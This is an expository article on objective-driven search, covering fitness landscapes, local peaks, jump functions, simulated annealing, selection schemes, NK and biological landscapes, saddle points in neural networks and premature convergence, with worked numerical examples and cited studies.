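# Objective-driven search, local peaks and open-ended problems

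## Search, fitness and landscapes

Objective-driven search methods solve problems by trial. They generate possible solutions, score each on how well it meets a stated goal, and continue from the highest-scoring ones. Engineers use them to schedule factories and tune robot controllers, and biologists describe natural selection in much the same terms. A well-known weakness of these methods is that they often settle on a solution that is better than any similar one but far worse than the best available.

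A driver with twenty addresses to visit can order them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Each order is a candidate, meaning a possible solution. A computer that checked a million candidates a second would need about 77,000 years to check them all. A search can therefore check only a tiny sample, and its success depends mostly on how it picks that sample. Most searches create new candidates by changing ones they already have. The step that makes these changes is called the variation operator; for the driver, it might swap two addresses. Two candidates are neighbours if one such change turns one into the other, so with swaps each route has 190 neighbours, one for each pair of addresses.

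The objective function gives each candidate a number, such as deliveries per hour, that measures how well it meets the stated goal. Fitness is the number that determines which candidates the search keeps and varies. The two are usually the same, but a designer can separate them to help the search. Suppose a factory must finish a rush order by Friday. The last step cannot start sooner unless an early step does, but moving that early step forward may not change the finishing time by itself. A score based only on finishing time gives this useful change no credit, so the planner can add some credit for early steps to the fitness without changing the goal. *Evolutionary Computing*, an overview of the field, describes fitness as a heuristic estimate of a solution's quality, so it can be inaccurate.

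### Peaks, valleys and basins

A fitness landscape can be written as a triplet (S, V, f), in the notation of *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012). S is the set of candidates, V assigns each candidate its set of neighbours, and f assigns each candidate a real number, its fitness, which can be pictured as height. Many studies use strings of ones and zeros as candidates and count two strings as neighbours if they differ in one digit. A string of length N then has N neighbours, in a space of 2ᴺ strings.

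A local peak is a candidate fitter than all its neighbours, though some authors allow neighbours to be equally fit. The global peak is the fittest candidate anywhere, so it is also a local peak, usually one of many. A fitness valley is the set of less fit candidates between a local peak and a higher one.

A row of ten positions is enough to show all of this. Each position is a candidate, its neighbours are the positions next to it, and its height is its fitness.

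| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Height where a steepest climb ends | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Position 3, at height 5, is a local peak, and position 8, at height 9, is the global peak. Positions 4, 5 and 6 form the valley between them, since all three have heights below 5.

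The table's bottom row comes from hill climbing, the simplest search on a landscape. Its steepest version runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting candidate.
2. Work out the fitness of every neighbour.
3. If the fittest neighbour is fitter than the present candidate, move to it and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

From position 1, the climb goes to position 2, then to position 3, and stops there because both neighbours are lower. From position 10, it goes through position 9 to position 8. Position 5 is at the bottom of the valley, so both directions lead up. Its left neighbour has height 4 and its right neighbour has height 3, so steepest climbing goes left and ends one move later at position 3, whose height of 5 makes it a much lower peak than position 8.

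Tanaka, Takadama and Sato (2026), in *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes*, define the basin of attraction of a peak as the set of all starting candidates from which local search ends at that peak. In symbols, if LS(x) is the candidate at which a climb from x stops, the basin of peak l is

B(l) = { x : LS(x) = l }.

In the example, positions 1 to 5 are the basin of the lower peak, and positions 6 to 10 are the basin of the higher one. If no two neighbours have equal fitness, the basins divide the whole space among the peaks. As Tanaka and colleagues point out, this kind of search therefore finds the global peak only if it starts inside that peak's basin. A random start among the ten positions has a 50% chance of doing so. On a landscape where the global peak has a tiny basin, a random start is very unlikely to fall inside it, however high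 the peak is.

Peaks and basins both depend on how the search is designed. If a single move can cover up to four positions, position 3 is no longer a peak, because position 7, with height 6, becomes its neighbour. Basins also change with the climbing rule. A climber that accepts any improvement, and picks a direction at random at position 5, will go right half the time and reach height 9. So calling a problem "full of local peaks" makes little sense unless we specify which steps the search can take.

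### Searching with a population

Hill climbing follows one candidate at a time, while an evolutionary algorithm keeps many, loosely imitating biological evolution. Suppose an engineer wants a neural network to control a walking robot. The network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, and each list is a candidate. The engineer starts with 100 random lists, then repeats the same steps.

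The first step is evaluation, in which the robot walks under the control of each list, and the distance it covers before it falls is that list's fitness. Selection then keeps, say, the best 20 lists and discards the rest. Variation fills the 80 empty places with new lists made from the survivors, and the population goes back to evaluation. The loop ends when some list is good enough or the computing budget runs out. *Evolutionary Computing* classes this scheme as generate-and-test, or trial and error.

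Two variation operators are standard. Mutation makes a small random change to one candidate, such as nudging one weight. Recombination builds a new candidate from pieces of two or more old ones. For example, joining the first half of 11110000 to the second half of 00001111 gives 11111111, which differs from each parent in four digits. Recombination can therefore reach strings in one step that a climber changing one digit at a time could reach only through several intermediate strings. In more recent systems, the variation operator can be a language model that rewrites a program.

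The designer also sets the selection pressure, which is how strongly a search favours fitter candidates when it chooses which to keep or copy. Keeping the best 20 out of 100 applies more pressure than keeping the best 50. Another common method, tournament selection, draws a few candidates at random and keeps the fittest. Drawing larger groups increases the pressure.

On the ten-position landscape, the loop might start with four candidates at positions 1, 4, 6 and 10, whose heights are 1, 4, 3 and 4. It keeps the best two, at positions 4 and 10, and each produces one child a single step away. If the children land on positions 3 and 9, the population has heights 4, 4, 5 and 7, and selection keeps positions 3 and 9. If their children land on positions 2 and 8, the search has found the global peak after two rounds, even though half of the starting candidates were in the wrong basin.

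The search does badly from a different start. If the candidates are at positions 3, 4, 5 and 6, the best two are 3 and 4, so the first selection discards position 6, the only candidate in the basin of the higher peak. A population protects a search against a bad start only while its candidates remain varied.

Gradient descent and reinforcement learning, two of the main ways to train neural networks, are also searches guided by a score. Gradient descent calculates which small change to all the weights would reduce the network's error fastest, makes that change and repeats. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more reward.

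### Wright's landscape

The picture of fitness as a landscape comes from Sewall Wright, a founder of population genetics, the mathematical study of how populations change genetically. Wright presented it at the 1932 International Congress of Genetics in a paper in which, according to Gavrilets in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, he aimed to explain in nontechnical terms a mathematical theory he had published the year before. The idea of using drawings came partly from the congress's organiser, Wright's mentor E. M. East, who feared that biologists would miss the point without them, according to Pigliucci (2008) in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*. Dietrich and Skipper note in their history of the metaphor that Wright borrowed the look of a topographical map, with peaks for gene combinations of high adaptive value and valleys for those of low value.

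Geneticists in Wright's time guessed that a higher organism had at least a thousand genes. Wright calculated that even a thousand would allow many orders of magnitude more combinations of gene variants than there are particles in the universe. A species can occupy only a minute part of that space, and Wright drew the map because he wanted to know how evolution reaches the rest.

The paper's first figure is closer to the modern definition than the famous map is. It shows a series of polyhedra whose corners are gene combinations. The largest has 32 corners, each of which is one step from five others and two steps from ten. Strings of five ones and zeros have the same structure. Wright drew his contour map in two dimensions, although he acknowledged that a faithful drawing of even the 32-corner case would take five dimensions, plus a sixth for adaptive value, and that a real species would need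 about 9,000.

Wright wrote that on that map "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but there may be innumerable higher peaks beyond the valleys. He thought the central problem of evolution was how a species keeps moving from lower peaks to higher ones. He argued that this required "some trial and error mechanism on a grand scale", which could work only if natural selection did not strictly control the species.

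Wright proposed that a species could reach a higher peak if it were divided into many small local populations. Chance matters more in small groups, so some would drift off their peak, through less fit combinations, and a few would come within reach of a higher one. Those groups would then spread at the expense of the others. Biologists have argued over this "shifting balance" ever since, and Pigliucci reports that after more than seventy years they had not settled how likely the process is.

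Pigliucci criticizes the landscape picture itself. No measure of distance lets gene combinations be arranged on a flat surface so that each borders only those one change away, so the contour lines have no clear meaning. The picture may also exaggerate how isolated peaks are, because a space of thousands of dimensions may contain paths around valleys that a flat map cannot show. He also questions Wright's problem, because if natural selection only removes what fails to survive, a species on a modest peak is not stuck in any sense that needs a remedy.

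These objections are weaker for computer search. A programmer specifies the candidates, neighbours and fitness exactly, so "local peak" has a definite meaning even when nobody can draw the landscape. An engineer who wants the best route or the best robot also has a reason to care about ending up on a lower peak. The warning about dimensions still applies, because intuitions from hills and valleys are a poor guide to how often a search with thousands of possible moves gets stuck. Finding that out takes calculation or experiment.

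### Three ways a score can fail a search

Sometimes a search gets stuck on a local peak even though the score is accurate. Position 8 is the best of the ten and has the greatest height, but a climber at position 3 has no step that would take it higher. A search with time to check every candidate would find position 8.

In other cases the score misleads the search. This can happen even when the wanted candidate has the highest score, if the slopes near the search's current position lead away from it; researchers call this deception. Position 5 is a small example, since its fitter neighbour lies on the side away from the global peak, so deception overlaps with the problem of local peaks. A worse fault is an objective function whose maximum is not what anyone wanted. Suppose the heights in the table are only a stand-in for some other quality, and the best candidate by that quality is at position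 1. Checking all ten positions would then select position 8, and a stronger search would only reach that wrong answer sooner.

The last difficulty is that some problems are open-ended, meaning that nobody can list or score their worthwhile results in advance. A composer looking for a new style of music faces such a problem. Listeners may recognise a good style when they hear it, but nobody could have described it beforehand well enough to rank the attempts that led up to it. Open-endedness is harder to define exactly. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) gives one formal definition, based on whether a system's products are both novel and learnable to an observer.

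## How a climbing search stops at a local peak

A search that rejects every worse candidate can leave a local peak only by landing beyond the valley in a single step, as the four-place climber did when it left position 3, because it rejects any candidate inside the valley. The wait for such a step depends on the valley's width, and an exact formula gives the wait on one artificial landscape.

### The jump function

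Doerr and Kötzing (2021), in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy*, analyse a search on the jump function, the landscape that theorists have used most to study how algorithms leave local peaks. Its candidates are strings of n bits (ones and zeros). If |x| is the number of ones in string x, the fitness of x is

f(x) = |x| + k, if |x| ≤ n − k or |x| = n

f(x) = n − |x|, otherwise.

With n = 20 and k = 3, each additional 1 raises the fitness until the string has 17 ones and a fitness of 20. The fitness then drops to 2 at 18 ones and 1 at 19 ones, so all 1,140 strings with 17 ones are local peaks. Each is three bits away from the global peak, the string of 20 ones, which has a fitness of 23.

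The search is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which is about as simple as an evolutionary algorithm can be. It keeps one string. In each trial it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy is at least as fit.

Once the search holds a string with 17 ones, it accepts only two kinds of copy: another string with 17 ones, which brings it no closer, or the string of 20 ones. To produce the latter, a trial must flip all three zeros, each with probability 1/20, and leave all 17 ones alone, each with probability 19/20. For any n and k, the chance of a successful leap is

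p = (1 − 1/n)^(n−k) · n^(−k).

Every local peak has the same p, so the expected wait is 1/p trials. For n = 20 and k = 3, that is about 19,000 trials. For k = 5, it is about 6.9 million, more than six times as many as it would take to check all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. With n = 100 and k = 10, a computer making a million trials a second would wait nearly eight million years on average.

Starting in the valley, close to the best string, rarely helps, because fitness there rises with distance from the best string and the search climbs back to the local peak. A search that starts with 19 ones out of 20, one bit from the best string, has about a 3% chance of reaching it the first time its fitness changes. Otherwise it moves away. Doerr and Kötzing proved that from a random start the chance of avoiding the leap is of order 2⁻ⁿ, whatever the width of the valley. The chance of starting on the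 best string is already 2⁻ⁿ.

The jump function is an extreme case, because the search must leap from the local peak straight to the best string. Bambury, Bultel and Doerr (2022), in *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics*, suspect that real problems seldom demand this, and they study a version in which the valley ends before the global peak. If the local peak is five bits from the best string but the valley is three bits wide, the search can land on any of the ten strings made by turning three of the five zeros into ones, and climb normally from there. For n = 20, the expected wait falls from 6.9 million trials to at most 1,900. The wait therefore depends heavily on the number of fitter candidates across the valley, as well as the distance to them.

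### Going downhill on purpose

If a search gets stuck because it refuses worse candidates, one remedy is to accept some of them. Simulated annealing proposes small changes and accepts every improvement. It accepts a change that lowers fitness by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is called the temperature. The designer lowers T as the search goes on. If T stays fixed, the procedure is the Metropolis algorithm.

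On the ten-position landscape, a walker going right from position 3 must accept a loss of 1 and then a loss of 2. The chance of accepting both is e^(−3/T), where T is the temperature. This is 22% at a temperature of 2, but only about six in a million at 0.25. Annealing is therefore sensitive to a valley's depth, whereas the leap depends on its width, so annealing is well suited to long, shallow valleys.

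To cross the valley in the jump function with n = 20 and k = 3, a walker that changes one bit at a time must accept a loss of 18 on its first step off the local peak. At a temperature of 1, it would accept that loss about once in 66 million attempts. At a temperature of 18, it would accept it 37% of the time, but it would also accept 95% of one-point losses and wander among strings with about ten ones. No fixed temperature both keeps the search near the top and lets it cross the valley. The run-time bound that Bambury and colleagues cite for the Metropolis algorithm on jump functions is exponential in n.

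Cooling slowly enough guarantees success in the long run. Bruce Hajek proved in 1988 that if the temperature at step t is c/ln t, the probability of being at a global peak tends to 1 exactly when c is at least the depth of the deepest valley that holds the search on a lower peak. In the 20-bit example that depth is 19. Cooling to a temperature of 1 would then take e¹⁹ steps, or about 178 million, even though the landscape has only about a million candidates.

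Evolutionary algorithms can also give up fitness through comma selection, which picks the next parents from the current parents' offspring alone. The best candidate is then lost unless some offspring equals it. Plus selection never loses the best candidate because it picks from parents and offspring together. Many practitioners use comma selection in the hope that a population able to move downhill will also leave local peaks.

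In *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*, Doerr (2021) proved that comma selection does not help a search escape local optima on jump functions. The reason lies in the selection pressure, which depends on the ratio of offspring (λ) to parents (μ). When each of n bits flips with probability 1/n, an offspring is an exact copy of its parent with probability close to 1/e, or 37%. A parent has λ/μ offspring on average, so it leaves at least one exact copy on average only if λ is more than about 2.7 times μ. Well below that ratio, the population keeps losing its best members, and an earlier theorem that Doerr cites shows that it then needs exponential time on any landscape with few global peaks. Well above it, with enough offspring, the population hardly ever loses its best fitness and behaves much like plus selection. Doerr found that these two ranges overlap, leaving no useful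 range between them. From λ = 2μ upwards, for almost all settings of interest, comma selection is no faster than plus selection apart from minor terms.

Comma selection does help on a different landscape, the cliff function. With n = 30, fitness rises to 19 at 19 ones, drops to 10 at 20 ones, and then rises steadily to 20 at 30 ones. One step down is enough to escape the local peak, because fitness then rises all the way to the global peak. A single parent with comma selection solves this in polynomial time, while plus selection almost certainly needs at least n^(n/4) evaluations. But the best runtime guarantee for comma selection grows as n²⁵, too large a bound to be useful in practice. Doerr suspects that hard real problems look more like the jump function, where fitness rises back toward the local peak, but leaves the choice of model to the reader.

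### Better leaps

The other remedies still reject worse candidates but try to make the leap more likely. The simplest is to flip more bits. The table gives the expected number of trials to get from a local peak to the best string when n = 20, calculated for four ways of making the new string.

| Valley width k | Flip each bit with chance 1/20 | Flip each bit with chance k/20 | Flip exactly k random bits | Recombine two local peaks with no zero in common |
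|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,007 | 666 | 190 | 16 |
| 3 | 19,133 | 4,695 | 1,140 | 64 |
| 4 | 363,500 | 22,200 | 4,845 | 256 |
| 5 | 6,907,000 | 76,600 | 15,504 | 1,024 |

The best mutation rate for long strings is close to k/n, and for k = 5 it cuts the wait in this example by a factor of 90. But the designer has to know k, and a rate that is off by a constant factor increases the run time by a factor exponential in k. A high rate also hinders ordinary climbing. When each bit flips with probability 5/20, only 2% of trials change exactly one bit, compared with 38% at the usual rate.

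Two methods work without knowing the valley's width. One draws a new mutation rate for each trial from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most rates are low but high ones are not very rare. The other, stagnation detection, starts with small changes and makes larger ones once it has failed for so long that a fitter candidate nearby is unlikely. Both are nearly as fast as the best fixed rate on jump functions. But Bambury and colleagues found that which method is faster depends on the valley. A local search with stagnation detection is faster than the heavy-tailed method on the standard jump function, but much slower on some of the landscapes where the leap need not be perfect.

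With any of these, the chance of finding the right change still falls as problems grow. If a search must flip k particular bits out of n, and it flips k bits at random, its chance of picking the right ones is one in C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. For n = 1,000 and k = 5, that is one in 8.3 trillion.

Recombination can do far better because it uses information that two candidates already contain. If two 20-bit strings each have 17 1s, and their 0s are in different places, they differ in six positions. A child that takes each bit from either parent with equal chance has a 1/64 probability of getting a 1 in all six. Mutation alone would need about 19,000 trials.

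This works only if the parents have no zeros in common, but in a population descended from one successful string they usually share all of them. In the proven run times that Bambury and colleagues collect, a population with recombination and ordinary settings needs time of order n^(k−1) log n at most, which saves less than a factor of n. Mechanisms that keep the population varied reduce this to n log n + 4ᵏ, where 4ᵏ is the 64 in the example.

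A fourth approach, used by the compact genetic algorithm, is to store probabilities between rounds instead of candidates. The algorithm keeps the probability that each bit is a one, starting at 1/2. In each round it samples two strings, compares their fitness, and shifts the probabilities slightly towards the fitter string wherever the two differ. Its samples are spread out, so the search as a whole is not located at any one peak.

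Doerr (2019), in *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the cGA on Jump Functions*, proved that with suitable settings this method very probably crosses a valley of width k < (1/20) ln n in time of order n log n, which is no more, up to a constant factor, than it needs with no valley at all. However, even for a billion bits, (1/20) ln n is barely more than 1, and a jump function with k = 1 has no valley. A valley of width 2 meets the condition only when n exceeds about 10¹⁷, so the theorem does not cover a valley in any string a computer could store. The factor of 1/20 may come from the proof and not from the algorithm, so the method could well do better in practice. Doerr (2019), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA*, also showed that the run time is at least exponential in k, whatever the size of the shifts.

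### How interactions between parts create peaks

The jump function has a valley because its designer put one there, but in most problems valleys come from parts that work only in combination. Suppose a machine has a nut and a bolt, each with either an old or a new thread. Its fitness is 5 if both threads are old, 9 if both are new, and 2 if there is one of each. Changing either part alone makes the machine worse, so the old pair is a local peak.

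Biologists call any dependence of one mutation's effect on the rest of the genes epistasis, and they call the nut-and-bolt pattern reciprocal sign epistasis. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews what mathematicians have proved about this pattern. If no two neighbours have equal fitness, a landscape with several peaks must contain the pattern somewhere, and one with m peaks must contain it at least m − 1 times. But a landscape can have a single peak even though almost any two genes, taken alone, show the pattern.

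The NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and Edward Weinberger published in 1989, lets a researcher set how much the parts of a candidate interact. A candidate has N parts, each a zero or a one. Each part's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other parts, and fitness is the average of the N contributions. For each part, the model assigns a random contribution to every combination of these K + 1 states.

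With K = 0 the parts are independent, so a climber can reach the single peak by setting each part to its better state, in any order. With K = N − 1 every part affects every other, so flipping one bit replaces all N contributions with new random values, and neighbouring strings have unrelated fitness values.

Counting the peaks of the random landscape takes only a line. A string has N neighbours, and it is a peak if it has the highest fitness of the N + 1. Each of them is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). There are 2ᴺ strings, so the expected number of peaks is

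2ᴺ / (N + 1).

This gives about 93 peaks among 1,024 strings for N = 10, about 50,000 peaks for N = 20, and about 10²⁸ for N = 100. Climbs are also short. A climber that picks at random among its fitter neighbours moves, on average, halfway up the remaining ranks with each step, so it soon runs out of fitter neighbours. Climb length grows only with the logarithm of N, and averages fewer than ten steps even for N = 1,000.

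Fewer interactions mean fewer peaks, but they don't always make it easier to climb from one string to another. Srivastava and colleagues report that if K stays fixed while N grows, the chance that any uphill path joins two distant strings falls to zero, however much fitter the second one is. When few parts interact, a pair like the nut and bolt behaves the same way whatever the rest of the machine looks like, so changing other parts first doesn't help. A path between distant strings involves many such groups of parts, and eventually one of them blocks it. In a completely random landscape, by contrast, the effect of each change depends on every other part. A step that is downhill now may be uphill after some other change, so a low string very often has an uphill path to a distant high one.

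*Evolutionary accessibility of mutational pathways* (2011) conjectured that, as the number of genes grows, at least one uphill path to the top becomes certain in every model it studied except the completely random one. This result shows that the conjecture is wrong for NK landscapes with a fixed K, where the chance of such a path falls toward zero.

### Do large spaces trap a search?

Pigliucci, however, warns that flat maps may exaggerate how isolated peaks are. A candidate with thousands of neighbours is a peak only if every one of them is worse, which seems unlikely. The formula for random landscapes partly supports this, since the share of strings that are peaks falls from 9% at N = 10 to 1% at N = 100. But the number of peaks rises enormously, and a climber still ends on one of them. The jump function is a simpler counterexample, because a string of a million bits has a million neighbours,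 and at the local peak all of them are worse. How isolated peaks are depends on how fitness is arranged in the space, so the question has to be studied on real landscapes.

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured one of the largest fitness landscapes so far. They varied nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. The nine letters encode three of the enzyme's amino acids, and four possible letters at each site give 4⁹ = 262,144 variants. They grew the variants together in the antibiotic, in six replicate cultures, and sequenced the DNA before and after to see which had become more common. This gave fitness values for 99.7% of the variants.

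Most variants (93%) had an enzyme that barely worked. Papkou and colleagues therefore analysed a connected region of 135,178 variants, containing almost all the working ones and their non-working neighbours. It had 514 peaks, and 408 of these were less fit than the bacterium's normal gene. They then simulated a million evolving populations from random starting points, moving each one uphill one mutation at a time. Although only 74 peaks counted as high, 76.5% of the populations reached one of them, after 5.6 mutations on average. In more detailed simulations, with competing individuals and realistic mutation rates, 73.1% reached a high peak.

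The high peaks were easier to reach than the low ones partly because their basins were much larger. Papkou and colleagues counted a variant as part of a peak's basin if any uphill path led from the variant to the peak, so basins could overlap, unlike basins defined by steepest climbing. The median low peak had a basin of 28 variants, while the median high peak's basin held 69% of the whole region. Nearly half of all variants had an uphill path to all 74 high peaks, and a thousand populations that started from the same variant typically ended on about 30 different ones. There is also a chemical reason. Nearly all working enzymes have one of two similar amino acids at the second of the three positions, and 78% of the successful climbs began by acquiring one of them.

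So most climbers can reach good peaks even in a landscape with hundreds of poor ones. Good peaks here are roughly the top 14%, and almost a quarter of the populations stopped at lower ones. Papkou and colleagues also point out that they examined three positions in a single gene.

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, tested whether the result is typical. They repeated the simulation and got 76.4%. Across six measured landscapes, including the full version of this one, the chance of reaching the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4%, for a sea anemone's fluorescent protein, to 96.9%. On completely random landscapes it was about 25%.

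Li and Zhang also found that the bacterial landscape was less rugged than Papkou and colleagues had said. The original paper described the 514 peaks as similar to the number in a completely random landscape. Li and Zhang traced this to an error in the calculation. It took the chance that a random variant is a peak and applied it to the working variants alone, which are fitter than average and so more likely to be peaks. When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values among the working variants, they got about 1,490 peaks, nearly three times as many as in the real landscape. Climbers reached high peaks at least as often on an artificial landscape of similar size and ruggedness, made by adding random noise to a smooth slope. The 76.5% is therefore about what one should expect from a moderately rugged landscape.

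Li and Zhang conclude that how often climbers do well depends largely on ruggedness, whereas Srivastava and colleagues call ruggedness a poor predictor. The two claims concern different comparisons. Within one kind of landscape, such as a slope with more or less noise, extra peaks make high ones harder to reach. Across different kinds, the number of peaks helps little in predicting success: NK landscapes with few interactions have few peaks but blocked paths, while random landscapes have a great many peaks but open paths. Neither the number of peaks nor the existence of a path is enough to determine how often a climber reaches the top.

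Srivastava and colleagues report that if every mutation helps less, or harms more, the more mutations the gene already carries, then every peak has uphill paths from the string with no mutations and from the string with all of them. If 0110 is a peak, for example, climbers can reach it from 0000 by adding the two middle mutations in either order, and from 1111 by removing the first and last mutations in either order. Weaker forms of this pattern, known as diminishing returns, are common in evolution experiments, and the bacterial enzyme shows them near its highest fitness.

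### Neutral ridges

Many landscapes also have level ground. An RNA molecule folds into a shape that depends on its sequence of letters, and many sequences give the same shape. If fitness depends only on shape, a population can move step by step through these sequences without losing fitness, and each step brings new sequences within reach. A connected set of equally fit candidates like this forms a neutral ridge. In a space with many dimensions, such a ridge may run from one peak to the foot of a higher one.

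Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022), in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, tested how much this helps. They used eight computer models that turn sequences into shapes: two of RNA folding, two of self-assembling tiles, and four of simplified proteins. They gave each shape a random fitness, so that only the arrangement of the sequences could help a climber. They then picked two shapes at random, made the second the fittest, and checked whether a path that never went downhill led from the first to the second.

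In six of the models, the chance of finding a path was between 67% and 99.5%. In the other two, both models of loosely folded proteins, it was about 1% or less. Only five to eight sequences gave each shape on average in those two, compared with about 40,000 in the smaller RNA model, so there were hardly any ridges to follow. Further tests support this explanation. When Greenbury and colleagues swapped shapes between random sequences until the ridges broke up, the chance of finding a path fell from 97% to 38% in the smaller RNA model and from 67% to zero in one of the protein models. Letting only some of the positions mutate also closed off paths, which is good evidence that extra dimensions help when ridges exist.

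A ridge that borders e other shapes is a dead end only if its own shape is the fittest of the e + 1. With random fitness, the chance of this is 1/(e + 1), so large ridges, which border many shapes, are seldom traps. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* (Srivastava, Louis and Martin, 2026) shows that the sizes of such ridges and the number of shapes next to each are enough to predict how rugged the landscape will be.

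A path is useful only if the search takes it. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* describes simulations with ten versions of RNA, which differ in which letters can pair up. For each version, the researchers ran 1,000 climbs on each of 200 random landscapes. On average, more than 80% of climbers reached the highest fitness in only three versions, including the natural one. Ridges don't help on the jump function either. A search there can drift among the 1,140 strings with 17 ones, but they are all three bits from the best string.

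An uphill path can also be too long to finish. The review by Srivastava, Bank and colleagues describes single-peaked landscapes, built by computer scientists, on which a climber can never get stuck but may need an enormous number of steps. In one with only 120 genes, a population that gained a fitter mutation every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the top. Nobody knows whether such landscapes occur in nature.

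### Saddle points in neural networks

The best-known version of the argument about dimensions concerns neural networks. The goal of training is to lower an error, so the traps are local minima instead of local peaks. Gradient descent slows to a halt wherever the slope is zero in every direction. Such a point is a minimum if the error curves upwards in all directions, or a saddle, like a mountain pass, if it curves upwards in some and downwards in others. The search can still get out of a saddle.

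If the curvature in each direction were equally likely to be up or down, a flat point with n independent directions would be a minimum with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is practically zero for a network with a million weights. The directions of a real network are not independent, so the calculation only suggests what to look for. Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues used a better model from statistical physics in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). In certain random functions of many variables, flat points with high error almost always have many ways down, and minima are common only near the lowest error. The researchers saw the same trend when they trained small networks on images. The higher the error at a flat point, the larger the share of directions that led down. They argued that slow training blamed on local minima was often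 caused by the search moving slowly past a saddle.

Later work supports part of this. In 2018 two groups, one led by Felix Draxler and the other by Timur Garipov, looked for paths between pairs of separately trained networks. They found curved paths along which the error stayed almost as low as at the ends, much like the neutral ridges of RNA, so solutions that had looked like separate valleys were part of one connected region.

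Bad minima do exist, however. Also in 2018, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir studied a network with one layer of 6 to 20 units that had to copy another network of the same size, so a perfect solution existed. They proved, with a computer's help, that the error still had local minima that were not perfect, and in their experiments gradient descent often ended in one. Adding a few more units than the task needed made this much less common. That fits the experience that large networks train well, and suggests that spare capacity matters more than the number of dimensions as such.

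These findings apply to smooth landscapes and to training error, which can be very low in a network that does badly on new data. They also depend on the gradient, which combines information about every direction. A trial-and-error search has to find a way out by chance. Even with no trap, this can take many trials. When a single bit is wrong in a string of a million, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs about 2.7 million trials on average to find the one flip that helps.

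## How selection uses up variety too early

A population can cross valleys that stop a single climber, but only while its members differ. On the jump function, recombination needs two parents with zeros in different places to cross the valley. Selection reduces this variety, because every extra copy of a fit candidate replaces another candidate. A search that loses its variety before it finds a good enough solution has converged prematurely.

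In his 1975 doctoral thesis, Kenneth De Jong counted a gene (here, one position in a string) as converged when at least 95% of the population had the same value. With 250 candidates, that means 238 or more. Two randomly chosen parents then differ at that position less than 10% of the time, so recombining them rarely makes a difference there. If the last few copies of the rarer value disappear, only mutation can bring it back. De Jong's criterion measures only uniformity, so it doesn't show whether a population has settled on the global peak or is stuck on a poor one.

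### How quickly one candidate takes over

Suppose a search uses tournaments of s candidates, and copies of the best candidate make up a share P of the population. A tournament misses them only if all s draws do, which has probability (1 − P)^s, so the expected share after one generation is

P′ = 1 − (1 − P)^s.

If the best candidate starts as a single copy among N, the share of all the others after t generations is (1 − 1/N) raised to the power sᵗ, or about e^(−sᵗ/N). This falls to 1/N, a single remaining candidate, when sᵗ = N ln N. Taking logarithms gives the takeover time, which David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb published in 1991:

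t = (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s.

For N = 250, takeover needs about 10 generations with tournaments of two and under 4 with tournaments of seven.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best candidate, s = 2 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 98.3% |
| Share of the best candidate, s = 7 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 17.8% | 74.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

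A larger population delays takeover only a little. With 2,500 candidates instead of 250, it takes about 14 generations at s = 2. A candidate that is 0.1% better than the rest spreads as fast as one that is twice as good, because a tournament selects the fitter candidate regardless of the margin.

The formula leaves out mutation and recombination, which keep producing new candidates and so slow the takeover. It also leaves out luck. With tournaments of two, a single best candidate has a 13.5% chance of being lost in the first generation because it enters no tournament.

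### Drift and hitchhiking

Variety also disappears when all candidates are equally fit. If each place in the next generation goes to a copy of a randomly chosen candidate, about 37% of candidates leave no copy. Over many generations, these random losses eventually leave only one of the two values at each position, a process biologists call random drift. In a population of N candidates, a position that starts evenly split loses one value after about 1.4N generations on average, or roughly 350 generations for a population of 250.

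Drift makes a population lose good solutions for reasons unrelated to their fitness. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) describes a landscape with two equally high peaks. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm samples both at first and later settles on one by chance. Recombination doesn't help if the peaks are at opposite ends of the space, such as a string of all zeros and a string of all ones, because a child of the two falls somewhere between them.

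Mitchell and colleagues' main experiment examined a faster way of losing variety. They designed a landscape that should have been ideal for recombination, using strings of 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block of eight ones earned 8 points. Each completed quarter of the string, made up of two adjacent blocks, earned another 16, each completed half another 32, and the full string another 64, for a maximum of 256. With recombination, a population of 128 found the best string after an average of 590 generations over 50 runs, compared with 1,022 without it.

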